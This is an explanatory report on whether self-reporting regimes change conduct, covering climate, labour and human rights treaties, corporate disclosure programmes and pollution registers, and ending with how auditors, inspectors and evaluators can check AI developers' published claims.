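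The first biennial transparency reports under the Paris Agreement were due by 31 December 2024. C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice* (2024) warned that countries were unlikely to finish their reports in the five weeks between that November's climate conference and the deadline. The Öko-Institut's *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025) found that 86 parties met the deadline and another 12 sent related information without a full report. The number of parties that had submitted reports rose to 90 by 22 January 2025, according to UN Climate Change's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), and to 105 by 27 February, according to Pingault and Martius's *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (2025).

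The agreement then had 195 parties, so 44% filed on time and 54% filed within two months of the deadline. The European Union and its 27 members count as 28 parties, and counting them as one would lower the February total from 105 to 78. Small island states and the least developed countries may report at their own discretion, so some of the missing reports broke no rule. The second round, due on 31 December 2026, will give outsiders their first chance to compare two reports by the same country under these guidelines.

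### Reports on conventions a country never ratified

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and trade unions all vote, adopts conventions, which bind only the members that ratify them, and recommendations, which are not binding. Its 1919 constitution required members to report annually on the conventions they had ratified. In 1946 the members extended the reporting duty to recommendations and unratified conventions, under Article 19.

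Each year the ILO's Governing Body picks a subject and sends every member the same questionnaire about the relevant standards. A government that has not ratified a convention must describe its own law and practice, state how far these already give effect to the convention, and explain what is preventing or delaying ratification. It must also send a copy of its report to the main employers' organisations and unions, which can comment. A committee of independent legal experts combines the answers into a General Survey, which delegates of governments, employers and workers debate at the ILO's annual conference.

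Reports on practice show what a country does, whether or not it has ratified a convention. A country that has not ratified the convention on labour inspection may employ many more inspectors than one that has, so counting ratifications would rank the two in the wrong order. Asking governments what difficulties they face is also useful, because if many name the same obstacle, the fault may lie in the convention.

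Article 19 is much less useful for following a single country. The subject changes from year to year, and the ILO may not return to the same convention for a long time. The General Survey describes patterns among the members and usually doesn't assess each one. If a member submits none of these reports for five years, the experts name it in their annual report and the conference may ask its government to explain, but the ILO can't take any stronger action.

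### The United Nations committees

Nine core human rights treaties each have a committee of between ten and 23 independent experts, whom the member states elect. Reports fall due every two to five years under most of the treaties. The Convention against Torture requires the first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. Creamer and Simmons describe a review that runs roughly as follows:

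1. The state files its report, and some committees then send it a set of questions before the review. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the questions come first and the state's answers count as its report.
2. Campaign groups and national human rights institutions file their own accounts, known as shadow reports.
3. A government delegation travels to Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. Committee members ask about missing information, conflicts with other sources, and earlier recommendations on which they see no progress.
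4. The committee publishes its "concluding observations", which contain recommendations. Most lawyers do not regard these as legally binding.
5. The state's next report should say what it did about them.

The UN arrived at this procedure after weaker ones had failed. In 1956 it asked its members to report every three years on how they were carrying out the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not a treaty. Forty-one states, or half, replied in the first round, and 67, or more than 80%, replied in the second. The filing rate was high, but the Human Rights Commission gave the reports only a perfunctory review, and the body that took over the task in 1965 generally didn't read them.

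Later committees did read the reports, but throughout the 1980s a Soviet-coordinated bloc of members prevented them from judging individual countries. Committees began to publish conclusions on each country only after the Cold War, so outsiders have few recommendations from before the 1990s to compare with a state's later conduct.

### Late and missing reports

Many states still do not report on time. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the Convention against Torture (15.4%) had never filed their first report (Creamer and Simmons, 2019, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*). Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 states had at least one later report overdue. The total of 62 states (38%) includes some whose deadlines the committee had officially moved.

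*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that a state's likelihood of reporting on torture depends heavily on whether its neighbours report, its commitment to human rights and the capacity of its institutions. New democracies are much less likely to report than other states, but their reports tend to be exceptionally frank. Autocracies often file reports that admit very little. A missing report is therefore not a reliable sign that a state has something to hide, and a government that files on time may be hiding more than one that files nothing.

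The committees also add to the delays. Their members are unpaid, and they sometimes take more than a year to respond to a report. The queue would have been even longer if every state had filed on time.

Some committees now use information from other sources to review states that have not sent a report. This seems the best available response to a missing report, since the state loses the chance to give its own account first and gains little by waiting. But it works only if others have evidence to send the committee.

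### Does ratification change what states do?

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), an influential statistical study by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, examined the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the representation of women in politics. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than countries that had not. But once Hathaway controlled for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was often associated with worse practices.

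Hathaway thought that treaties let governments earn credit for expressing support for a goal. Because monitoring was weak, a government could get that credit without changing its conduct, and might even face less pressure to change. If she was right, an index that gave states a point for each ratification would partly reward states that had not changed their conduct.

Her comparison can't show that ratifying a treaty made any country behave worse, because a government may ratify to quiet critics of its abuses. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* makes the related argument that, if governments decide at the same time whether to ratify the Convention against Torture and whether to comply with it, researchers should model the two decisions together.

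Human rights observers have also become better informed and stricter over the decades, so a country that behaves as it did in 1980 may get a worse rating today. The political scientist Christopher Fariss adjusted the ratings for this in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2018) and found a positive relationship between ratification and compliance, so the dispute over ratification is partly about how to measure compliance.

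### Separating the effect of reporting from willingness to report

In their 2019 study, Creamer and Simmons looked only at parties to the Convention against Torture. They followed 154 of them from 1988 to 2014 and asked whether those that went through more reviews treated people better afterwards. They measured treatment with Fariss's scores, which cover torture, political killings, disappearances and similar abuses. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation.

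Willing and capable states may report more often and would have improved anyway, which makes the effect of reviews hard to isolate. Suppose ten capable states each improve by four points and ten weak ones by one point, whether or not anyone reviews them. If eight of the capable states and two of the weak ones are reviewed, the reviewed states improve by 3.4 points on average and the others by 1.6. Reviews then appear to add 1.8 points even though they have no effect.

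Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by giving more weight to the states that behaved unexpectedly. They first estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, and then weighted it by the inverse of the probability of what actually happened:

weight = 1 / probability of the state's actual review history

In the example, a capable state had an 80% chance of a review, so each of the eight reviewed capable states gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A weak state had a 20% chance, so each of the two reviewed weak states gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. With these weights, the reviewed and unreviewed groups each count as ten capable states and ten weak ones. Both groups then improve by 2.5 points on average, so the false effect disappears.

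The actual probability estimates used wealth, population, democracy, the presence of a national human rights institution, openness with economic data, the number of treaties ratified, how many neighbours reported, and the state's previous score and reviews. The results are for scores two years after a review. A single review had a small effect of 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Each additional review in a state's history added about 0.235, a statistically significant effect. For comparison, Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in the year after its 2004 Orange Revolution.

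The weights correct only for differences the researchers could observe. Creamer and Simmons therefore calculated how large a hidden advantage the reviewed states would need for the result to lose significance at the 5% level. They found a threshold of 0.1, which they describe as a little under a third of the effect, although it is about 43% of 0.235. This is a fairly small advantage, since countries' scores can change by more than that in a single year.

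Argentina shows what such an advantage might look like. Creamer and Simmons also compare the size of their effect with Argentina's improvement of 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the leadership of the army and police. The torture committee also reviewed Argentina in November 2004. A government that wants to clean up its police may well be the kind that submits its reports, and its intentions could not be inferred from its wealth or its previous year's score.

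States that never reported started with better scores than states that did, but were later overtaken, so good performers were not the only ones taking part. This is some evidence against the suspicion that states with good records report more. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that states about to improve report more, because a badly behaved government that had decided to reform would also start with a low score, report often and improve.

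The study is decent evidence that repeated reviews are associated with modest improvements, and a similar pattern appears for women's rights. It doesn't establish how much of the improvement the reviews caused, and it provides very little evidence that filing a single report changes anything.

### How a report could change conduct

A report might affect a government long before any reviewer reads it, because officials have to collect the facts for it. For their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons read every state report under four treaties, which cover civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights. In 1990, fewer than 10% of reports on civil and political rights contained relevant statistics. That share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005 and has fluctuated since. The reports don't show whether the figures are accurate, but critics can dispute a specific published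 number.

Follow-up questions are meant to make the next report more precise. Reports under all four treaties have become more responsive to the committees' earlier concerns. Part of this change may be automatic, because under the simplified procedure a state can hardly avoid the subjects on the committee's list.

Shadow reports let the committees compare the official account with another one. After Ecuador reported on torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's account, and the committee noted the inconsistencies in its conclusions. Argentina's report on women's rights barely mentioned the abuse of female prisoners by male staff, and local groups then brought it to the committee's attention.

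A review's findings matter most if people in the country under review use them. In 15 Latin American countries, newspaper coverage of the torture convention peaked in the year of a review. In May 2009 the convention's committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the convention, and that September President Michelle Bachelet proposed a law to do so, citing the recommendation. Her bill never left the lower house. A second bill became law in 2016, but only after senators dropped an article that would have ruled out amnesties for torture and time limits on prosecuting it.

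In 2004, the committee recommended that Argentina set up a national body to inspect prisons, but Congress began to act only after UN experts visited in 2012. One senator urged his colleagues to hurry because the experts would be coming back. This is limited evidence, but it suggests why repeated reviews might achieve more than a single one.

Creamer and Simmons say they did not test whether any of these mechanisms caused the improvements. They chose Latin America partly because its press, elections and campaign groups gave the process a fair chance of working, and they expect it to work less well in stable autocracies. A study they cite found that even in three rich democracies, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the process.

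### What measures conduct and what encourages it

Four features of these systems help an outsider find out what a state has done.

| Feature | Paris Agreement | ILO Article 19 | UN human rights committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common format | Shared tables, but each country picks its own indicators | The same questionnaire for every member | Shared guidelines, with extra questions for each country |
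| Repeated rounds | Every two years | Rarely on the same convention | Every two to five years, if the state files |
| Rival reports | No formal place in the expert review | Comments by employers and unions | Shadow reports |
| Published questions to a country | From other governments | Few | From the committee, before and during the review |

A common format exposes omissions, and repeated rounds of reporting show change. Publishing the questions put to a state lets readers see which ones it avoided. Only rival reports include evidence that the government did not select, so they are the most valuable of the four for checking whether the government's report is true. Under the Paris Agreement, scientists can partly check a country's report without them by estimating its emissions from fuel statistics and other sources, but nobody can estimate torture in a police station that way.

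Other features encourage states without measuring anything. UN Climate Change's *COP29 Celebrates First Biennial Transparency Reports as Vital Enablers of Climate Action* (2024) describes how, at the November 2024 climate conference, the head of the UN's climate secretariat gave certificates to countries that had filed their reports early. A country could have received one even if its report showed it would miss its target. Experts from the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre and a related support programme commented on 27 draft reports before countries submitted them. The human rights committees praise progress, and UN staff train officials to collect data.

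Help with drafting may well lead to better reports and perhaps better policies. It also makes a report's quality a poorer guide to the government behind it, since a well-organised report may owe a lot to those who helped write it.

Rival reports from local and international groups also have gaps. Between 2007 and 2014, the torture committee typically received more than five for each state report, and in most years local groups filed more of them than international ones. Several governments have complained that the committees rely too much on unverified claims. Groups file few reports where torture is rare and more where it is common, but where the state tortures systematically, local groups are much more reluctant to report than international ones. Someone counting only local reports could therefore confuse a country with very little torture with one where people are afraid to write about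 it.

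## What happened when companies in other industries reported on their own conduct?

Companies have reported on their own pollution, safety and treatment of workers for decades, some because they promised to and others because a law required it. As with governments' reports under human rights treaties, researchers have asked whether having to report changed companies' behaviour and whether the reports were accurate. These questions need separate answers, although people often merge them. A factory could cut its emissions from 100 tonnes to 70 but report only 50, or it could accurately report 100 tonnes every year without improving.

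Scholars of organisations call a gap between an organisation's formal policies or reports and its daily practice "decoupling". A company may adopt a code of conduct, appoint a manager to run it and describe both in a report, while people on the factory floor work as they always have. This can happen without anyone lying, since every sentence in the report may be true and senior managers may sincerely believe that the code made a difference. To detect decoupling, an outsider needs evidence of what the company does, not just its description of its policies, and usually other companies to compare it with.

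### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after its reputation had collapsed. The most damaging event was the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones.

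The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, made the programme a condition of membership. Companies accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but let companies decide how much pollution to prevent. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so even a small reduction, such as using less office paper, could arguably have satisfied it.

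Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. The study followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

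The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year, and scored each facility on the difference:

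relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size, branch and year

Companies that joined already tended to be dirtier than their peers. After 1990 they also improved more slowly, relative to their branch of the industry, than companies that stayed out. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8.

A second comparison covered total emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about two. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could have truthfully reported a large cut and credited Responsible Care for it. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the credit was doubtful.

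Whether the programme slowed its members' improvement is much less certain. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have declared their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn critical attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve. Their firmest conclusion is that members did not improve faster than non-members.

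The study compared membership with pollution and did not examine the members' self-assessments, which may have been quite accurate. A company that had adopted 90 of the practices could have honestly reported that number, and outsiders would still have learned very little about its emissions.

King and Lenox worried that such a programme could even make the worst companies harder to find. Without it, companies would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common badge acts as a "smoke screen" that hides those differences, and after an accident a careless company can cite the badge as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

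The programme later became stricter. In 2002 one of its defenders told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Responsible Care introduced third-party monitoring more generally in 2005. Berliner and Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2014) cites later research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that members then began to pollute less than non-members.

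This is encouraging evidence for outside checks, but the management system also changed, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the checks alone. Public criticism may have helped too. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox contributed directly to the programme's improvement.

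### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment. It added a tenth principle, on corruption, in 2004. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then publish an annual "Communication on Progress", restating its support, describing the practical steps it has taken and giving any measurements of the results. The Compact does not verify these reports. Its executive director, Georg Kell, said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments" and that it deliberately kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with serious problems could learn from others.

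The Compact does remove companies that fail to report. At first it took a company off the list of members after four years without a report, and from 2009 it did so after two. In 2014 the Compact expelled 657 companies, according to Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants*. The 372 expelled in the second half of that year had all failed to report for two years running. A company that mistreated its workers could stay if it filed a report every year. The list of members therefore shows fairly well which companies file. The Compact's own 2008 review found that the reports covered commitments and management systems more than performance.

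Berliner and Prakash studied 2,950 companies listed on American stock markets between 2000 and 2010, of which 42 joined. They measured conduct with ratings from KLD, a firm that rates companies for investors by counting "strengths" and "concerns". In the categories they used, a company could earn a strength for a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and a concern for substantial emissions, hazardous waste or a recent controversy over labour in its supply chain.

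Large companies attract more of both, so comparing members with non-members at one moment would have been misleading. Berliner and Prakash compared changes instead, a method known as difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among companies that joined − change among other companies over the same years

Companies that joined gained about 1.1 more strengths (policies and programmes) than the others. They also gained about 0.5 more concerns, meaning that the problems those policies were supposed to address became worse.

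Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in 2009 that KLD's count of environmental concerns was related to companies' pollution and regulatory record, but that its count of environmental strengths was not. Someone who scored the Global Compact's members on their policies would have concluded that joining had made them better companies.

When Berliner and Prakash compared members only with non-members of similar size and profits, the increase in concerns was smaller but still statistically significant. They also considered whether membership led raters to scrutinize companies more closely. Raters did seem to pay more attention to members' strengths, but there was no clear sign that they did the same for concerns.

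There are still reasons to doubt that joining made companies behave worse. Companies that later joined already had more concerns than others, and the matching did not account for whether those concerns were growing. A company might join because it expects trouble. To address this problem, Berliner and Prakash also predicted membership from how many other companies in the same sector had joined. But a scandal over clothing factories, for example, could lead many clothing companies to join and also add to each one's concerns. The sample also included only 42 members, all publicly traded in the United States. The study is much better evidence that membership in the Compact was no sign of good conduct than that the Compact did harm.

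### Statements under the UK Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires a similar kind of report. A business that supplies goods or services in the UK and has an annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement every financial year. The statement describes the steps the business has taken to ensure that there is no slavery or human trafficking in its operations or supply chains. A company's board must approve the statement, and a director must sign it.

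The Act lists six subjects that a statement "may" cover, including the company's policies, its checks on suppliers and its training for staff, but requires none of them. A company can also comply by stating that it has taken no steps. Parliament presumably expected few companies to say this, because customers and investors would read it.

A company that publishes nothing runs little risk of a penalty. The government can ask a court to order it to publish a statement, but section 54 itself sets no fine for failing to publish, and there is no well-known case of a government using the power. An independent review of the Act, led by the politicians Frank Field and Maria Miller and the former judge Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, reported in 2019 that an estimated 40% of eligible companies were not complying, and that some of those that did comply treated the statement as a tick-box exercise. In October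 2024 a House of Lords committee was still calling for stronger duties and proper sanctions.

The 40% figure is an estimate, because there is no official list of the companies the duty covers. It also measures only whether companies published a document. Filing could rise from 60% to 100% while forced labour in supply chains increased, decreased or stayed the same. A researcher could check whether a company trained its buyers, but couldn't check a general description of its commitment to human rights.

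### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American law has required facilities in covered industries to declare how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The duty applies if a facility has at least ten full-time employees and either makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a chemical in a year or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the declarations in the Toxics Release Inventory, where people can look up nearby factories. King and Lenox took their emissions figures from this register.

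Companies' declared releases of toxic chemicals fell by 46% between 1988 and 1995. In 2006 the EPA reported that releases had fallen by another 45% since 1998 (Environmental Protection, *EPA Reports Overall Decrease In Toxic Chemicals Released Into Environment*, 2006). The two figures cannot be combined into a single trend because the EPA added chemicals and industries to the register between the two periods.

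Nobody can say with much confidence how much of this fall the register caused, because the duty began for all covered facilities at once and there are no comparable declarations from before 1987. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The register could have added to that pressure by showing people whom to blame, but companies would have had a reason to waste fewer chemicals without it.

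A drop in the declared number also doesn't always mean that a factory released less. Suppose a factory declares 100,000 pounds one year and 60,000 the next. The table lists five possible explanations.

| What changed | Pounds declared | Pounds actually released |
|---|---|---|
| The factory installed equipment that captures the chemical | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| It lost customers and produced less | 60,000 | 60,000, until the customers return |
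| It adopted a lower estimate of how much escapes | 60,000 | Still 100,000, if the old estimate was right |
| A new rule left some releases out of the count | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| It replaced some of the chemical with one that is not on the list | 60,000 | 60,000, plus an unknown amount of the substitute |

Only the first is clearly an improvement in conduct. The second lowers pollution without any effort by the company, and the last may help or harm, depending on the substitute. In the other two, only the accounting changed.

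One way to tell these apart is to ask the factories. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) reports a telephone survey in which the Hampshire Research Institute asked facilities what caused their reductions, including how much came from changes in plant operations and how much from changes in production. Such a survey can uncover accounting changes that a plant manager is willing to explain. It is less likely to uncover deliberate understatement, because the manager who filed the number is also the one answering the questions.

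A change in reporting rules can mislead anyone who reads the totals without the notes, even if every company reports honestly. The EPA announced that companies had declared slightly less pollution for 2004 than for the previous year, although declared releases into water rose by 10%. The agency's own analysis attributed the overall reduction mainly to changed reporting standards for mining, which lowered that industry's declared pollution by 14%. OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions* pointed out that the total would have risen slightly without that change.

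Some facilities did not file at all. An enforcement drive in Minnesota found many of them, but they tended to be small polluters, so their absence had little effect on the totals. The register could therefore be a reasonable guide to the industry's pollution without reliably showing which companies obeyed the law.

### How outsiders caught inaccurate declarations

A declared number is more useful than a statement of good intentions because someone else can measure the same thing. For some chemicals, the EPA has monitors that record concentrations in the air. Factories do not control these monitors, so the readings provide an independent check on what factories report.

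Suppose a monitor near a factory reads 10 units, five from the factory and the rest from traffic and other sources. The factory then declares that it has cut its emissions by 60%. If that is true and nothing else has changed, its contribution should fall from five units to two, and the monitor should read seven. If the monitor reads nine, the factory's contribution has apparently fallen only to four, a cut of 20%. The declaration may still be accurate if traffic has grown or the wind has shifted. One such gap is therefore a reason to ask questions, but similar gaps around many factories are much harder to explain by changes in traffic or wind.

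In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared the air emissions companies reported with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. Many of the reports may still have been accurate, but an outsider could not take a large reported reduction as proof that the air had improved as much.

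They also looked at the digits in the declarations. In many sets of naturally occurring numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit *d*:

share of numbers beginning with *d* = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1, 18% with 2 and fewer than 5% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so its value begins with 1 for much longer than it begins with 9. People who guess or invent figures usually fail to reproduce this pattern.

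The law doesn't apply to every kind of data, so de Marchi and Hamilton checked whether the concentrations measured by the monitors followed it. Where the first digits of those measurements became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the same pattern in the plants' declarations. The declarations for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, didn't show it. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not giving accurate estimates of their emissions of either chemical.

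A digit test can flag a suspicious set of numbers without any measurement of the pollution, but it cannot identify which factory's figures are wrong or by how much. Both rounding and dishonesty can distort the digits. The test also misses an important kind of false report, consistent understatement. Halving every number in a set that follows Benford's law produces another set that follows it, so a whole industry could report half of its true emissions and pass. The inventory's figures as a whole fit the law, which is some reassurance about widespread invention but very little about consistent understatement. A monitor could detect the latter, at least in principle.

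Companies' reports can become more accurate when the regulator pays more attention. The EPA tightened its oversight of lead in 2001, and *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) used a digit test to compare factories' reports from before and after the change. By that measure, the reports became significantly more accurate. The finding doesn't show whether factories released more or less lead after 2001.

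Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated public figures on the EPA's website which suggested that the air in Portland could cause cancer. Companies had declared the figures themselves, and no regulator had acted on them. The reporter found that the alarming figures were untrue. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (2019) also found errors in the data on hazardous substances from publicly owned sewage treatment works. Anyone who ranks polluters by their declarations could therefore accuse the wrong one, even if the figures have been public for years.

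### Mine safety records in financial reports

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. It requires companies that own American mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include the mines' safety records in those reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had been publishing records of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, but Senator Jay Rockefeller, who introduced the provision, said there was no requirement to publicly disclose safety records.

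The provision therefore gave the public no new facts, which makes it a rare chance to study the effect of publicity alone. The records had been hard to use because the website listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary or joint venture, and the affected companies owned an average of about 24 mines. An investor in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, would have had to know that Berkshire owned an energy company, which owned most of another company, which owned several mines. The new law required parent companies to gather these records and include them in a report signed by their top managers.

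*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to do this with 23,533 mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. It used data from 2002 to 2013 and the same difference-in-differences method as Berliner and Prakash. Whether or not the owner files with the SEC, inspectors must make a minimum of four visits a year to an underground mine and two to a surface mine, and they issue a citation when they find a violation.

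After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the mines it covered, relative to other mines. Injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, and the extra labour cost them about 0.9% of revenue. The drop in productivity makes the safety improvement more believable, because working more safely often means working more slowly, while better paperwork would probably not have affected how much coal the miners dug.

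The main alternative explanation is public anger after the Upper Big Branch disaster, which might have put more pressure on large, well-known companies than on private ones even without the new reports. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at an earlier law, which Congress passed after fatal accidents in 2006 and which applied to all mines. The two groups reacted to that law in the same way, and they had followed similar trends from 2000 until the middle of 2010. Neither check rules out some other cause specific to 2010, but together they make the new reports the most likely explanation.

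Sympathetic inspectors could also have created a false improvement by starting to record serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to disclose. Minor citations would then have risen at the mines covered by the law, but the researchers found no sign of that. The injury figures are easier to distort, because mine operators report injuries to the agency themselves, and a company with nervous investors might report fewer of them. But citations, which come from inspectors, fell by a similar proportion, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

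Investors seem to have paid attention. When an inspector finds an imminent danger and orders miners out, the company that owns the mine must tell investors within four business days. The agency usually posts the same information on its website within one day. Even so, share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around the company's announcement, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, and funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible reduced them most. Both reactions were stronger when the company announced an order than when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Managers who owned shares or expected to be judged by the share price would have had a reason to prevent another order, and some may have been embarrassed to sign the list.

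The mine owners disclosed findings that government inspectors had already made, so investors did not have to trust the companies' account of their own safety. The chemical companies' self-assessments and the Global Compact's reports were not based on inspectors' findings. Publishing them more prominently would have pressed companies to write them well, but there is no particular reason to expect that it would have made their factories safer.

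## Who can check a developer's report, and what does each check add?

No state routinely inspects AI companies the way the government inspected American mines, whose owners had to publish what the inspectors found. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement of SB 53 therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Since then, Illinois and California have passed laws on auditors, and leading developers have promised to let outsiders examine their models. Each kind of checker sees different evidence, so one might catch a false report that another misses.

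### Three ways to check one claim

Suppose a developer reports that "we restrict access to model weights". Under its policy, nobody may copy the weights of its best model without a manager's written approval, and its records show that it has granted such access 400 times.

If the company only makes this claim on its website, outsiders have some reason to believe it, because a false claim could bring a penalty under SB 53. But the claim is so vague that it would be true whether the company let in 40 people or 4,000.

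An auditor could ask for the policy, the list of 400 grants and the approvals, but would usually check only a sample. If 20 of the grants had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all 20 about 27% of the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them about 4% of the time. A clean opinion is therefore more informative if the auditor states how many records it checked. Even checking every record would show only whether the company followed its procedure in the cases it recorded. The auditor would probably not find a copy of the weights left on a server that the company had not listed.

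An inspector with the right to enter the building could look for that copy, try to download the weights from an ordinary employee's account, or compare the servers' own logs with the list of approvals. This is by far the strongest evidence of the three, but it covers only one day, and a company with a week's warning could fix or hide problems first. It also wouldn't show whether the restrictions could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Testing that would require someone skilled to try to break in.

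### Auditors whom the company hires

From January 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits covering the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty of large developers to follow their own. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied or materially deviated, and describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

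According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules. An auditor could discover that a second team never approved a model's safeguards, even though the developer's framework required it. The audit would reveal less about a company whose framework demanded very little. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the law doesn't define, so two auditors could reasonably examine quite different things.

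The developer also makes the redactions, has 30 days to publish the redacted version, and sends state officials the same copy. It might well be able to redact a damaging security finding on cybersecurity grounds. The developer must keep the full text while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

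California is setting rules for auditors before it requires anyone to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the text doesn't require any developer to use one of these organisations. A developer sued over harm from a model can cite an audit to a recognised standard as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

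Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law doesn't require it to report what it found at any particular company.

The second law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls comply with state law. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Someone who read only a press release about a successful audit could therefore miss that the company had refused to hand over its server logs.

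On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Business Standard notes that the auditors promised in the White House Accord would report only to the company's own board. A critical finding could therefore lead the company to fix a problem without anyone else hearing of it.

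### Evaluators who test the model

An evaluator tests the model, whereas an auditor mostly checks whether people followed a procedure. If a system card understated a model's ability to write malicious software, an evaluator could repeat the test and get a higher result, but would not normally learn who approved the release.

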